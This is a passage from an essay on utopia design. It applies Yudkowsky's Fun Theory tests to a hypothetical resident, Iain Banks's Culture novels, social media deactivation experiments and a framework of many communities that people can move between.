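| Give her $250 whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
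| Top her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give her $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

If Maria works, the first two policies lead to the same events, so we can't tell from a description of her day which one is in force. A checker has to ask what would have happened if she had done something else. Yudkowsky thinks the third policy helps her more than the second while interfering less.

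He raises the objection that it is odd to care how a helper reaches a decision if the decision is the same. His reply, which is a statement of taste, is that his own life isn't like a cure for cancer, because the effort is part of what he wants from it. He also worries, on practical grounds, that people who count on being rescued stop trying, as some children with large trust funds do.

Experiments give modest support to the idea that control matters. In 1976, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin encouraged residents on one floor of a nursing home to make their own decisions, and gave them plants to look after. On another floor, the staff took responsibility for the residents and watered their plants. Nurses rated the first group as more improved, and 18 months later 15 per cent of that group had died, compared with 30 per cent of the other. The study had only 91 residents and one floor for each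 treatment, so the difference in deaths could be due to chance. In a similar study, Richard Schulz let some residents decide when students would visit them. Those residents did better at first but declined sharply after the visits stopped, so a plan that gives people control and later withdraws it might harm them.

Yudkowsky cites only a remark that animals would rather reward themselves than be rewarded by a caretaker, and he suspects the citation is wrong. A better-documented finding is that many animals will work for food even when free food is available, though domestic cats mostly take the free food.

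Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules that are the same for everyone and simple enough to understand. He points out that people learn how gravity works and use it, rather than praying to it to spare their aeroplanes. One reader doubted that the rules could stay simple, since a rule such as "nobody starves" might take intelligence to apply. Yudkowsky answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them because they think similarly. However, a judge far cleverer than anyone in court would be harder to predict.

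Extra options can also weaken control. According to *31 Laws of Fun*, people dwell on the options they gave up, and a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way round it, even to people who don't take the easy way. Evidence for the first claim is mixed. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, against 3 per cent at a display of 24. But a 2010 meta-analysis by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found that having more options had an average effect near zero. The claim about easy ways round a challenge rests mostly on introspection.

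### Who needs her

The fourth step depends partly on how many people Maria compares herself with. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar predicted human groups of about 148 people from the relation between brain size and group size in other primates. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky calls it "more or less bogus" to take the rounded figure of 150 literally, and thinks a cohesive hunter-gatherer band typically has 30 to 50 people. *Dunbar's Number* (2025) reports that the bands and villages Dunbar reviewed averaged 148.4 people but ranged from 53 to 250. Life With Alacrity's *The Dunbar Number as a Limit to Group Sizes* (2004) suggests 45 to 50 active members for creative and technical groups. We shouldn't build a society around any of these numbers.

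Yudkowsky's reasoning works without an exact figure. Suppose Maria has 20 skills that other people care about, and her rank in each is a matter of independent luck. In a group of 50, the chance that she is the best at something is

1 − (49/50)^20 ≈ 33%

Among eight billion people, it is about one in 400 million. Similarly, studies of schools have found that students of equal ability tend to think less of their ability when their classmates are stronger. In 2012, Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that respect from the people around them predicted people's happiness better than income and education did.

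The evidence about being needed is weaker. Tara Gruenewald and colleagues followed Americans in their seventies for seven years and found that those who rarely felt useful to others were more likely to become disabled or die. But poor health can also make people feel useless, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* describes groups in an online game where everyone had a role and could leave at any time. It is one player's memory, but it shows that designers can make particular people needed by preventing any one character from doing everything.

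### Year 1,000 and the exits

Asking the same questions about year 1,000 exposes plans that depend on one great project or on avoiding one mistake. Suppose Maria lives beside a drug that nobody can quit after trying it, and each day she has a one-in-a-million chance of trying it. Her risk is about 3 per cent over 80 years, but 31 per cent over a thousand. Yudkowsky thinks such temptations should be correspondingly hard to reach.

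He also thinks a life needs consequences that carry over from one part to the next, so one brilliant video game after another would not make a life story. A reader replied that players can learn from one game, talk about it and bring what they learned to the next. If Maria does this, her games are no more disconnected than a musician's concerts. The rule is mostly a matter of taste, but a good test is to ask what from her first century still matters to her in her tenth.

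The last step begins with looking for people the description leaves out. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. A description of Maria's Tuesday in that city could leave out the child and still pass every earlier step. A checker should therefore also describe a day in the life of whoever would do worst under the plan, considering any machines that may have feelings as well as people.

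Exits are hardest to judge when people can edit their minds. Where changing the environment isn't enough, Yudkowsky prefers small mental changes to big ones. Peer could presumably ask his exoself to undo his love of table legs, but he has no reason to want that while he still loves them. A plan needs some protection that works without his asking, such as a set date when he gets his old preferences back and decides again.

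Being able to reverse a choice can also make people enjoy it less. In 2002, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported that photography students who could swap the print they had chosen ended up liking it less than students who couldn't, even though people generally preferred to have the option. That might justify making a choice of holiday final, but it is a poor reason to make changes to a mind irreversible.

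### The Culture

The novelist Iain M. Banks set most of his science fiction in the Culture, a civilisation without money or scarcity. According to Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny*, its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years and have glands that release drugs on command. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and population centres.

We can take Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), as our resident. He spends his days playing games, writing about them and going to parties. The Culture passes the first step because he has plenty of absorbing things to do. But as the novel opens, he has mastered nearly every game and is bored, so the Culture fails the second step for him. It doesn't fail that step for everyone, since his friend Yay is learning to design landscapes.

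On the third step, the residents make their own ordinary choices. But the machines get Gurgeh to travel to a distant empire whose politics revolve around a game. He has to play superbly, and he has more fun than he has had in years. He learns only afterwards that they intended his play to help bring the empire down.

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture does worst on the fourth step. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". Its answer is Contact, which investigates less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in them. Yudkowsky objects that a Mind could do this work better and faster, and that good works can't justify a society forever because eventually no one will be left to help. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in the Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch while the human children are "just along for the ride".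 He thinks that if people could have the same health and wealth without the Minds, they would prefer to remain the main characters.

One of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed, arguing that people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors, and that the Minds respect the judgement of a few of the Culture's humans. Another saw a problem with Yudkowsky's own preference that people gradually grow into Minds. Somebody would want to do it first and would then overshadow the rest, this reader argued, and holding her back because others aren't ready "is an odd moral stance".

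Yudkowsky's complaint is partly a matter of taste. Chess players have coped with stronger machines, and people in the Culture still have friends who want them in particular. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), a scholar of alien religions wipes tables in a bar because he enjoys it and other people like a clean table. He is rather like Peer, except that his work is useful to other people and he can go back to his research.

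There is a clearer gap at the fifth step. Most residents die long before year 1,000, and Yudkowsky complains that they never seem to get any smarter, which he suspects is related. Banks presents the deaths as customary and voluntary, so people who still had things to do could presumably keep living, but he says much less about how they would spend their time.

The Culture does best on whether people can leave. They can change their bodies and change them back, and whole factions have split off peacefully. It does worse on how it treats outsiders, because the inhabitants of the empire that Gurgeh visits never agreed to the empire's collapse. None of this shows how a real society of this kind would work. Gurgeh's boredom is also weak evidence about the other residents, because a contented Gurgeh would have made a duller novel.

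### When the measure becomes the target

Anyone who runs a society so that people have fun will want to measure fun and then raise the measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. For example, time spent on an activity was a reasonable sign of enjoyment in experiments where nobody had tried to increase it, but it is a worse sign for products whose designers earn more the longer people use them.

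Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this problem with TikTok and Instagram. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. Then they asked how much the students would want to be paid, or would pay, to have other students at their university deactivate too. The offers involved real money, so the students had a reason to answer truthfully.

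The 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues gives these average figures:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Active users better off if nobody used it | 64% | 48% |

By the usual economic measure, TikTok benefits the average user by $59. Compared with a campus without TikTok, however, the average user loses $28. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the difference to what a student misses from her friends if she alone leaves the app. Students who had no account would also pay for others to leave. The answers depend on students believing that a mass deactivation could happen and imagining it accurately. Students may also dislike an app for reasons other than a lack of fun, such as lost sleep.

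Other experiments suggest that habit matters too. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. The typical user wanted about $100 to do this, yet those who left became slightly happier on average and used Facebook about a fifth less after the payments ended. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song later estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That estimate relies on an economic model, but they also found that people cut their use substantially when they could set limits on themselves in advance.

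So a checker should ask Maria how long she spends on her favourite activity, how much she enjoys it, and whether she would vote to abolish it. If she plays a game for four hours a day, rates it highly and would still vote to abolish it, something may be wrong. Each of these answers can mislead, and a designer could learn to manipulate all of them. It would help if the checkers had nothing to gain from high scores.

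### One utopia or many

A plan could pass every step for Maria and still be wrong for her neighbour. To test how far people agree, Karnofsky asked several hundred of them to rate descriptions of utopia. No description averaged as high as 4 out of 5. Single properties did much better, and "no one goes hungry" was among those scoring at least 4.5. His other examples are an end to violent conflict and an end to discrimination by race or gender. All three describe the absence of something bad, so people can agree on them and still disagree about how to spend an ordinary day.

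In the description that scored best, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. Everybody was also wealthy and fulfilled, with strong friendships. Those details must have helped, but a version without them still came third. Karnofsky thinks an abstract picture avoids the sameness of most utopias by letting readers fill in what they like. But such a picture is hard to imagine and inspires few people. It also can't be checked for fun, because it doesn't describe what people do on an ordinary day.

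Karnofsky suggests a compromise based on Robert Nozick's idea of a framework in which people move freely between communities. In his version, everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without its clearest evils and another to constant pleasure. The other two lead to worlds of ambitious art, games and science, one of them with much less jealousy and disappointment. People also choose how they will return to the waiting room to reconsider. Someone might keep a pass code that brings her back at any time, or forget the room and find herself there again after ten years. Anybody can design another world and add a door to it.

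The second way of reconsidering is safer behind the door to constant pleasure, because nobody there would feel any need to recite a code. It could also interrupt Peer's passion for table legs every ten years, long enough for him to decide whether to go back to it.

Keeping many ways of life open also guards against choosing badly. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* lists questions a future society could get wrong, including the nature of well-being and which goods to ban, and argues that most have no safe answer. Suppose one of ten possible designs for society is excellent and the other nine are worthless. Choosing one at random for everybody gives a 10 per cent chance of success. Putting a tenth of the population in each gives the same expected value with no risk of total failure. If a fifth of the people in the bad designs then move to the good one each generation, about 90 per cent of the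 population will live there after ten generations.

That depends on people moving towards what is good for them. If a worthless design is more tempting, and a fifth of the people in the good one leave for it each generation, only about 11 per cent will remain after ten generations. The social media experiments show why freedom to leave may not be enough. Every student could delete TikTok, but many stayed because the others did. A group that wanted to live without it would have to leave together, and might need rules to stop its members from going back.

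Children are another difficulty, because they grow up in a world that somebody else chose. Their parents' community could teach them that the other worlds are wicked, or fail to teach them anything they would need there. Somebody therefore has to make sure that children learn about the alternatives, that every exit works and that no community tortures its members. Whoever does this will need power over all the worlds, and will be hard to keep out of the residents' affairs. Yudkowsky's preference for simple rules that apply to everyone would limit this power, but such rules work badly in cases like a parent hiding the exit from a child.
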